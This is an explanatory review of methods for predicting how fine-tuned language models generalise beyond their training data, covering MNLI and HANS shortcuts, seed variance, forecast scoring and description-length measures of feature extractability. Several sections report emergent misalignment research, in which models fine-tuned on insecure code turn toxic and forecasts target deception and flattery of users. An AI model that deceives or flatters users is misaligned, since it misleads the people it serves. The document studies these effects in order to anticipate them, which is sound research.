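# Predicting out-of-distribution generalisation of fine-tuned language models before training

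## What is predicted, from what, and how a prediction is scored

A language model is trained in several stages. In the first, pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights) and are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering medical questions. The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning in question, whether it has only been pre-trained or already follows instructions.

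A fine-tuned model can do well on data like its training set and still fail, or behave in unwanted ways, on inputs that differ from it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually train a model and audit it afterwards, which is slow and reveals faults only once the faulty model exists. The alternative is to forecast how the model will behave from measurements made before training.

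Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, following the gradient from the base weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ to raise the probability of the dataset's responses given its prompts. ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model has weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a low-rank form that freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, and trains only a correction BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model.

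Thinking Machines found that low-rank training matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. Its supervised comparisons measured loss, and models with equal loss can still behave differently on other inputs. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that low-rank models stay closer to their pre-trained knowledge and fit the new data less tightly than fully fine-tuned models do.

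Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write P_tr(X, Y) for the distribution that produces the training inputs and answers, and P_te(X, Y) for the one that produces the test cases. A test is in-distribution when the two are equal and out-of-distribution when they differ, which is called a distribution shift. A forecast has to specify which shift it covers, because the definition includes everything from a change of topic to a change of task, and no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training data.

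### A running example: MNLI and HANS

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the standard training set. Paid annotators were given a sentence and wrote three new ones: one definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The resulting 433,000 pairs are labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. They span ten genres of English, five of which appear only in the development and test data. This is a mild distribution shift. ESIM, a recurrent network of the time, scored 72.3% on the genres seen in training and 72.1% on the new ones.

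In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a much harsher test, HANS. They suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if "judge" and "actor" are swapped in the premise. HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but exactly half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

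The pre-trained model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it scored at least 95% on examples where the hypothesis followed from the premise. Where the hypothesis did not follow, it scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of overlap, while random guessing would score 50%. Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, but their accuracy was similar on the two kinds of example, at 75% and 77%.

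Newer models also have this difficulty. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned seven models newer than BERT, with up to 32 billion parameters, on MNLI. The models scored 51% to 62% on HANS as a whole, where chance is 50%. These scores are not directly comparable with BERT's, which average about 55% over both halves, because the newer models were fine-tuned on only 128 examples.

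### Why the data alone cannot fix the rule

Consider a training set of four pairs.

| Premise | Hypothesis | All words in premise? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old baker slept. | The baker slept. | yes | follows |
| The nurse sang and the baker left. | The baker left. | yes | follows |
| The baker slept. | The nurse sang. | no | does not follow |
| The nurse sang. | The nurse owns a boat. | no | does not follow |

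Here the *target feature*, the property that should decide the answer, is whether the hypothesis follows. Word overlap is a *spurious feature*, one that only happens to go with the right answer in these data. A learner that uses just these two yes-or-no features could adopt any of four rules that fit all four examples perfectly. The rules give different answers on kinds of pairs missing from the training set.

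| Rule for answering "follows" | Words overlap, but it does not follow | It follows, but words do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| It follows | right | right |
| Words overlap | wrong | wrong |
| Both hold | right | wrong |
| Either holds | wrong | right |

All four rules have zero training error, and a thousand more examples of the same two kinds would not rule any of them out. A learner settles on one because of its *inductive bias*, which is its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well. This preference comes from outside the data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, by counting along the number line. Another might guess "3,4 -> 3", because that string reuses characters from the original.

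Real datasets are rarely so evenly balanced between rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases in the MNLI training set that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could fit those 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT scored essentially 100% on HANS. It may have partly memorised the templates, since its results were mixed when they withheld whole types of pair from the added data. But the architecture could already represent something better than the shortcut, and MNLI contained too little evidence against the shortcut for BERT to learn it.

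### The problem as a function

The thing to forecast can be written as

Y = f(M, D, R, T)

where M is the base model, D the fine-tuning dataset, R the training recipe (full or low-rank, learning rate, number of passes over the data, random seed), T the test distribution, and Y the outcome. Anyone with the money can evaluate f by doing the training and running the test. A predictor is a cheaper function of measurements on M, D and T that lands close to Y.

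None of the arguments can safely be dropped. Adding HANS-like examples changed only D, but it took BERT from failing to near-perfect scores. With D fixed at plain MNLI, a network that reads sentences as parse trees scored 2% to 11% on HANS pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, depending on the type of overlap, while ESIM scored 1% to 2%. Both did badly, but the difference comes from the learner. The result also depends on T. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned one 30-billion-parameter model on SNLI, an older inference dataset built from image captions, and it scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, another shifted test set. "Generalises well" is therefore an incomplete description unless T is specified. The random seed in R also matters, because repeated runs of the same recipe can give different results, so a forecast should often be a probability.

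### Three different outcomes

The literature uses "generalisation" for at least three values of Y, and a predictor of one need not predict another.

*Accuracy on shifted inputs* is the share of right answers on T. It is the easiest to measure and the most common.

*Feature reliance* concerns which property of the input a model's answers depend on. Accuracy alone may not reveal this. ESIM was almost as accurate on MNLI's unseen genres as on the seen ones, yet its answers on HANS were consistent with relying almost entirely on word overlap. A high score on HANS can also mislead. Since the words overlap in every HANS pair, a model following the "both hold" rule in the table above would score 100% there without having learned what entailment is. Establishing reliance requires test pairs in which each feature appears without the other.

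*Side effects* are changes in behaviour outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. A test for them may have no right answers to count, and the developer may not have thought to run one. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that models fine-tuned on code with security holes behaved in toxic ways on general prompts, while models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not.

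Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour slightly, so a yes-or-no forecast of a side effect needs a threshold for what counts. Chen and colleagues count a failure mode, such as deception or flattery of the user, as having emerged only if its rate rises by a statistically significant amount and by more than it changes when the same model undergoes harmless fine-tuning. They measure the rate with multiple-choice questions, which they describe as a proxy for open-ended behaviour.

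### Three times of measurement

Predictors also differ in when their inputs become available, and this decides what they are good for.

A predictor that works *before any training* can use the base model's outputs and internal state, the dataset, and the results of earlier runs on other models. "Before" means before the run being predicted. A developer with ten candidate datasets can use such a predictor to discard nine of them without training on any.

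*After a short trial run*, one can extrapolate from a model trained for a few steps or on a small share of the data. This requires a short training run for each candidate and assumes that the model will keep changing in the same direction.

Some predictions are made *after the full run*, when the researcher has the finished model and lacks only the test labels. Much of the work with "predicting out-of-distribution performance" in its title makes predictions at this stage. Yu and colleagues use "performance prediction" to mean estimating a trained model's accuracy without test labels, for example from its confidence on unlabelled test inputs. This saves labelling costs but cannot help anyone choose a dataset before training.

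Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token, on hundreds of test prompts before fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. A regression on those activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to each prompt were. This is a borderline case of prediction before training, because the activations predate fine-tuning but they fitted the regression to scores from the fine-tuned model. It shows that the base model contains information about which prompts will get misaligned answers after fine-tuning, which is a weaker result than a forecast made without data from a fine-tuning run.

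### Scoring a forecast

Some predictors only rank candidates. Suppose a developer has four datasets and a predictor ranks them A, B, C, D by expected accuracy on HANS, while the true order turns out to be A, B, D, C. *Spearman correlation* measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 to 1. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs ranked in the right order, here five out of six, or 0.83, where chance is 0.5. The number of items matters as much as the correlation when judging a predictor. With four items, 4 of the 24 possible orderings have a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random ranking would do this well one time in six.

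Other predictors give a probability that an event will happen. *AUROC* is the chance that the forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The *Brier score*, for which lower is better, is the mean squared difference between the forecast pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

In an example with ten planned fine-tuning runs, two will produce a side effect (the positives) and eight will not (the negatives). A forecaster gives the positives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Of the negatives, one gets 0.4, two get 0.2 and five get 0.1. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a positive and a negative, and the positive has the higher probability in all but one, where 0.3 is paired with 0.4. AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94. The squared differences between forecast and outcome add up to 0.65 for the positives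 and 0.29 for the negatives, and dividing the total by ten runs gives a Brier score of 0.094.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.94 | 0.094 |
| Same order, each p replaced by 0.5 + p/2 | 0.94 | 0.289 |
| Always 0.2 (the true share of positives) | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The forecasts in the second row are all far too high and have a worse Brier score than a constant 0.5, but AUROC misses this because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models will err, explains this limitation. The constant forecasts show that a forecaster can get a low Brier score without examining any model or dataset. Always forecasting the share of positives, q, gives a score of q(1 − q). That is 0.16 at 20% positives and 0.09 at 10%, a case worked out in *On misconceptions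 about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025). So a Brier score of 0.09 can be good or worthless depending on how rare the event is, and scores from test sets with different rates of positives are not comparable.

Plain accuracy has the same problem. About 22% of the cases in Chen and colleagues' test set are positive, so answering "no" every time is right about 78% of the time. Their baselines include a constant prediction of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. A constant prediction of 0.22 would score about 0.17, which is harder to beat.

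Hoessly notes that even perfect forecasts have a Brier score close to q(1 − q) if every case carries about the same true risk, so such a score does not prove that a forecaster is useless. Suppose each of the ten runs had a true 20% chance of going wrong, with the outcome depending only on the random seed. Then 0.2 would be the best possible forecast for every run, and no measurement of the base model or the dataset could bring the expected score below 0.16.

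## Why in-distribution accuracy does not settle the matter

Repeating a fine-tuning run and changing only the random seed shows how much of the outcome is due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this with BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Their models had almost the same accuracy on MNLI but behaved very differently on HANS, an out-of-distribution test set.

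### One recipe, a hundred runs

"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" (McCoy et al., 2020) describes fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and made three passes over the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label. On MNLI's development set, which comes from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and all 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong.

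On HANS, where chance is 50%, the runs came apart, mainly on pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow.

| Type of pair | Example | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
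| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Someone who trained a single model could have seen a score of 0.0% on the swapped pairs and concluded that BERT ignores word order completely, or seen 66.2% and concluded that it has some grasp of it. Every run failed on the passives, so a forecaster could have predicted that failure with confidence, but the best possible forecast for the swapped pairs was a wide range.

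Agreement between runs can be much lower than 93%, even in-distribution. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds per task. On COPA, a test with two answer choices, the runs averaged 73.2% accuracy, but two runs gave the same answer only 67.6% of the time. Runs with that accuracy would agree about 60% of the time if their errors were unrelated, so most of the mistakes on COPA came from the seed rather than the question.

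McCoy and colleagues explain their result in terms of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the model's weights. They suggest that this surface has many local minima (points where any small change of the weights raises the loss), none of which the model favours over the others. Small random differences in initialisation and data order would then determine which one a run reaches. As remedies, they propose a model with stronger inductive biases, which would favour some minima over others, and training data that covers more linguistic phenomena, so that fewer minima correspond to models that fail to learn them. They did not examine the loss surface, so their explanation was still a conjecture.

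### Separate regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested the idea on the same 100 models. For two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they built a series of intermediate models,

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1,

and measured the loss of each on MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in one basin of the surface. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest value of

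L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

which is the loss in excess of what a straight line between the two endpoints would give. Their distance between two models, the *convexity gap*, is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line.

Grouping the models by this distance gave a large cluster and a small one of 12 models. On HANS pairs with overlapping words where the hypothesis does not follow, the large cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the small one 9.6%. The models in the small cluster treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. Those in the large cluster were more sensitive to syntax, but this led to a different shortcut. They tended to accept any hypothesis that forms a complete clause of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

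The distances came from MNLI loss, without any HANS examples, so the geometry does reflect how a model generalises. It predicted HANS accuracy better than sharpness did. But the means and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in HANS accuracy among the 100 models. Nearly all the remaining variance is within the large cluster.

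There are other reasons for caution. The clusters also differed on MNLI, at 84.4% and 83.9%. This gap is small but more than twice the standard deviation within either cluster, so some of the difference may reflect general quality. Curved paths of nearly constant loss connect models in different clusters, so the basins are not isolated from each other. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pre-training, did better on the same HANS pairs and showed no clear clusters.

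More recently, Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative minima by varying the learning schedule in one of their fine-tunings on narrowly harmful data. They wanted a run that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and they found no strong example. Either such solutions are rare in that case or changing the schedule is not enough to reach them.

The convexity gap compares models that are already trained, so it helps explain why they generalise differently but cannot forecast how well the next run will generalise.

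### Seed variation in newer and larger models

BERT is tiny by current standards, and there is less evidence on larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a substitute for repeated training that takes less compute. They took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group stayed near 0% accuracy because it had not learned the answer format, while the other reached at least the 25% expected from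 guessing. Nearly all runs failed when MMLU made up 5% of the data, and none did when it made up more than 20%.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not split at 10% MMLU, but it did at lower shares, so the larger model shifted the range where the seed matters but did not eliminate it. However, replacing whole layers adds more randomness than ordinary fine-tuning does, and the test questions resembled part of the training data. The same researchers also trained small models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits. When tested on 40-digit numbers, a real distribution shift, these models also often split into successes and failures.

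When outcomes split like this, the average is a poor forecast because few runs land near it. A probability of success is more informative.

Research on emergent misalignment includes the largest models with repeated fine-tuning runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds for almost all of them. They scored the alignment of the models' completions of 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one. Two models counted as misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one.

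| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

(* = statistically significant)

The yes-or-no count exaggerates the effect of the seed. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the threshold, since a gap of 0.99 failed the test in Llama while a gap of 1.00 passed it in Qwen3-30B-Base. The gaps themselves still changed a good deal with the seed, roughly doubling in Llama, but two seeds are too few to estimate the spread.

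Two other studies from 2026 support this. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that Llama-2, fine-tuned on data with 40% of the labels flipped, could either remain robust or collapse depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated a low-rank fine-tuning run, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

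If the out-of-distribution accuracy of models trained on two datasets differs by less than the variation between random seeds, one training run on each dataset cannot establish which is better. A predictor tested against the resulting ranking may be penalised for disagreeing with an order that is partly random.

### The ceiling on any forecast

Suppose a developer has a pool of candidates, each a combination of base model, dataset and recipe, and trains each with several seeds. The variance of the results then has two parts:

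Var(Y) = variance between the candidates' averages + average variance between seeds of one candidate.

Measurements of the base model and the dataset are the same for every seed. They can therefore account for the first part at most, and the best achievable R² (the share of variance that a predictor explains) is

R²_max = 1 − (seed variance / total variance).

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their pre-training seed and ended with losses within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the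 world, while the out-of-distribution test examples mixed cities from both regions.

Accuracy on the shifted test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, where chance is 0.06. In-distribution accuracy predicted shifted accuracy only weakly. The two correlated at 0.51, and many models that never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that did.

To separate the two sources of luck, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of these base models, chosen at random, with ten seeds each. The choice of base model explained 74% of the variance, and the fine-tuning seed explained the other 26%. A perfect predictor that used only the base model would therefore have an R² of 0.74 for a single run, or a correlation of about 0.86. When Yang and Park chose seven base models that ranged from bad to excellent, the ceiling rose to 0.90, simply because the models differed more.

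The 100 BERT models are at the other extreme. They share one base model and one dataset, so any measurement before training gives the same value for all of them and can explain none of the variance in their results. The best single forecast for the swapped pairs is the mean, 19%, and its typical error is 17 percentage points. So a claim that a predictor explains 60% of the variance is hard to judge without knowing how varied the candidates were and how much the results differ between seeds.

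The uncertainty also varies between base models. Among the seven base models, the two worst stayed at or below 0.10 with all fourteen fine-tuning seeds, and the two best never fell below 0.31. One in the middle ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. This resembles the Qwen result, where the seed mattered only for certain mixtures of data. A good forecast would include a separate error bar for each candidate.

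Forecasting an average over several runs is easier. Given the spreads Yang and Park report, averaging ten fine-tuning seeds per base model would raise the ceiling from about 0.74 to 0.97. An average suits a researcher comparing datasets, but a developer usually deploys a single model.

The seed is also available before training, so a predictor could in principle use it, but it is hard to find anything in it to measure. Yang and Park tried a version of this for pre-training. They took the initial weights and data orders of ten runs and trained all 90 new combinations. How well a run had generalised was almost uncorrelated with how well its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02).

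### One shifted test does not stand in for another

Even without seed noise, a forecast of out-of-distribution performance has to be for a specific test set, yet researchers often use one shifted test set and treat the score as a measure of overall generalisation. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether a model that does well on one such set also does well on others.

Simply correlating models' scores on two out-of-distribution test sets would be misleading. As a model learns a task, its accuracy tends to rise on all test sets, and models with higher in-distribution accuracy often have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. Two test sets can therefore look closely related only because accuracy on both rises with in-distribution accuracy. Removing this effect requires controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

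1. Fine-tune a model and stop at several checkpoints t. At each, record its in-distribution accuracy sₜ(in) and its accuracy sₜ(d) on every shifted test set d.
2. For each shifted set, fit a curve f_d that predicts sₜ(d) from sₜ(in).
3. Compute the residual, eₜ(d) = sₜ(d) − f_d(sₜ(in)). It is positive when the model does better on d than its in-distribution accuracy would suggest.
4. Correlate the residuals of two test sets across checkpoints:

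ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e(d₁), e(d₂)).

This is the *partial correlation*. An invented example with straight-line fits shows how much it can change the picture.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Test A | Test B | Residual A | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 49 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 55 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 | 63 | 59 | −2 | +1 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 | 61 | +2 | −1 |

The raw scores on A and B correlate at 0.85, but their partial correlation is −1, so whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B.

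Boglioni and colleagues applied the method to four sizes of OPT, a model family from 2022, and three of OLMo2, from 2024. They fine-tuned on either MNLI or SNLI and used seven other natural language inference datasets as out-of-distribution tests. They found that the same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. Neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger.

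This evidence is limited. The experiments used at most 128 training examples and three runs per setting, and the only task was natural language inference. The residuals compare checkpoints within fine-tuning, not different seeds or finished models. Several OPT models also stayed close to 50% accuracy on some of the tests. When a model performs at chance, the residuals are mostly noise, so their correlations would have no consistent sign anyway.

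Their plain accuracy scores show this more directly. The scores are averages over three runs for the largest model of each family, fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS (sentences with scrambled words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

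OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS, so which model generalises better depends on the test. A single "generalisation" score for each model could not predict the ranking on both tests.

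## Predicting which feature a model will rely on

A prediction of which feature a model will rely on can apply to many shifted test sets. If a developer knew that a model fine-tuned on MNLI would rely on word overlap, they could expect it to fail on HANS and on any other test where overlap does not predict entailment. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) proposed predicting feature reliance from two measurements, one of the base model and one of the fine-tuning data.

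They started from an apparent contradiction in research on BERT. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, had shown that BERT's representations contain a lot of grammatical information. A probe could recover who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy. With that information, BERT should not need to rely on word overlap, but it still does when fine-tuned on MNLI.

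### Ease and evidence

Lovering and colleagues consider a task with one target feature, t, and one spurious feature, s, each present or absent. In the running example, t is whether the hypothesis follows and s is word overlap. Training examples with both features, or with neither, fit a rule based on either feature. Lovering and colleagues therefore measure the evidence against s as the share of fine-tuning examples that are *s-only*, meaning that the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow.

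Pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut make up less than 0.1% of MNLI's training set. McCoy and colleagues corrected BERT by adding HANS-like pairs, which raised the share to about 3.5% if half of the added pairs contradicted the shortcut, as in HANS itself.

The other measurement is *extractability*, which is how easily a classifier can decode a feature from the base model's representations. The hypothesis is that the easier the target feature is to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer s-only examples a model needs before it adopts the target feature.

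### Measuring extractability in bits

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a feature can be extracted from a model's representations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, and it was 93.7% accurate. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. This probe was 96.3% accurate because it had memorised which tag went with which word.

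They instead count the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the representations. This count is the *description length*, and the method they call the online code estimates it as follows.

1. Alice has the representations and the labels, while Bob has only the representations. They agree on a classifier, its random seed and a training procedure, and they divide the n examples into blocks ending at n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_S = n.
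2. Alice sends the first n₁ labels without using a model. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no feature.
3. Alice and Bob each train the classifier on the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure and get the same classifier, so Alice never has to send its weights.
4. Alice uses the classifier to compress the next block. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gave it. This is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1.
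5. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

L = n₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ Σⱼ [−log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)]

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, j runs over the examples from nᵢ + 1 to nᵢ₊₁, and pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first nᵢ examples. In practice nobody sends anything. A researcher trains the classifier on larger and larger portions of the data and adds up its losses on the blocks that come next. A feature that the classifier picks up from a few examples gets a short code, and one that it has to memorise gets a long code. ELMo's real tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, which is the right way round.

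Lovering and colleagues compute one such length for each feature, on data where only that feature varies. For MDL(s), the classifier separates s-only examples from examples with neither feature. In their language experiments, the classifier for MDL(t) separates s-only examples from examples with both. They train the entire base model as the classifier instead of using its frozen activations, so each measurement is a series of small fine-tuning runs. The *relative extractability* of the target is MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is above 1 when the target is the easier feature to extract.

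Here is an invented case with 800 examples per feature.

| Labels | Classifier trained on | Bits per label, overlap | Bits per label, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 examples | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 201–400 | 200 examples | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 401–800 | 400 examples | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Total | | 128 bits | 470 bits |

The ratio is 128/470, or 0.27, so entailment is much harder to extract than overlap.

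### Why a harder target needs more separating examples

The 2021 hypothesis does not explain why ease and evidence should trade off against each other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation. They treat a network as if it chose the rule that gives the shortest total description of its training labels:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

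where N is the number of training examples. The first term is the online code minus what the labels would cost with the fully trained classifier. If the feature determines the label exactly, that final cost is close to zero and the first term is nearly the whole online code.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that N is 2,000 and the overlap rule takes 30 bits to describe. At an s-only share of 1%, there are 20 s-only pairs and 990 pairs with both features. The overlap rule has 20 exceptions among these 1,010 pairs, and recording which pairs they are takes about 142 bits, bringing the rule's total to 172 bits. A rule based on the target feature has no exceptions, so its total is the length of its description alone. The last four columns show which rule has the smaller total for targets of different difficulty.

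| s-only share | Total for overlap rule | Target takes 20 bits | 100 bits | 300 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | target | overlap | overlap | overlap |
| 0.1% | 51 | target | overlap | overlap | overlap |
| 1% | 172 | target | target | overlap | overlap |
| 5% | 506 | target | target | target | overlap |
| 10% | 782 | target | target | target | overlap |
| 20% | 1,132 | target | target | target | target |

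The model relies on the target feature even without s-only examples if the target is easier than the shortcut. With the hardest target, it relies on the shortcut even when a tenth of the data contradicts the shortcut. Dataset size also matters in this account, because doubling N at the same share of s-only examples doubles the number of exceptions to the shortcut but doesn't change the complexity of either rule.

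### What the ratio predicted

Lovering and colleagues first trained small recurrent networks from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They started with 200,000 training sequences, half "both" and half "neither", and replaced between 0% and 50% of them with s-only sequences.

| Target feature | MDL(s), thousands of bits | MDL(t), thousands of bits |
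|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 176 |
| Contains adjacent duplicates | 0.37 | 242 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 398 |

When the target was the presence of a 1, the networks made no errors once 0.1% of the data was s-only. When the target was whether the first number equals the last, they kept relying on the 2 even when a large part of the data contradicted it. These targets are extremes, and no target had a ratio between 0.002 and about 1.3.

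For the language experiments, the researchers wrote templates for grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and fine-tuned models to tell them apart. In one dataset, the target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement and leaves only the spurious feature, which makes the sentence s-only. The 20 datasets covered three grammatical phenomena and used spurious features such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words. Each began with 2,000 examples, so an s-only share of 0.1% meant two sentences.

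For each dataset, they found the smallest s-only share at which the fine-tuned model was nearly perfect (an F-score above 0.99), then correlated that share with the ratio. A negative correlation means that a smaller share was enough when the target was easier. They repeated the analysis with a related measure of ease, the area under the validation loss curve.

| Model | Spearman correlation, description length | Spearman correlation, loss curve |
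|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.02 |

The relation is moderate to strong for the four pre-trained transformers and holds under both measures. When the ratio was high, these models learned the target feature without any s-only examples, as the hypothesis predicts.

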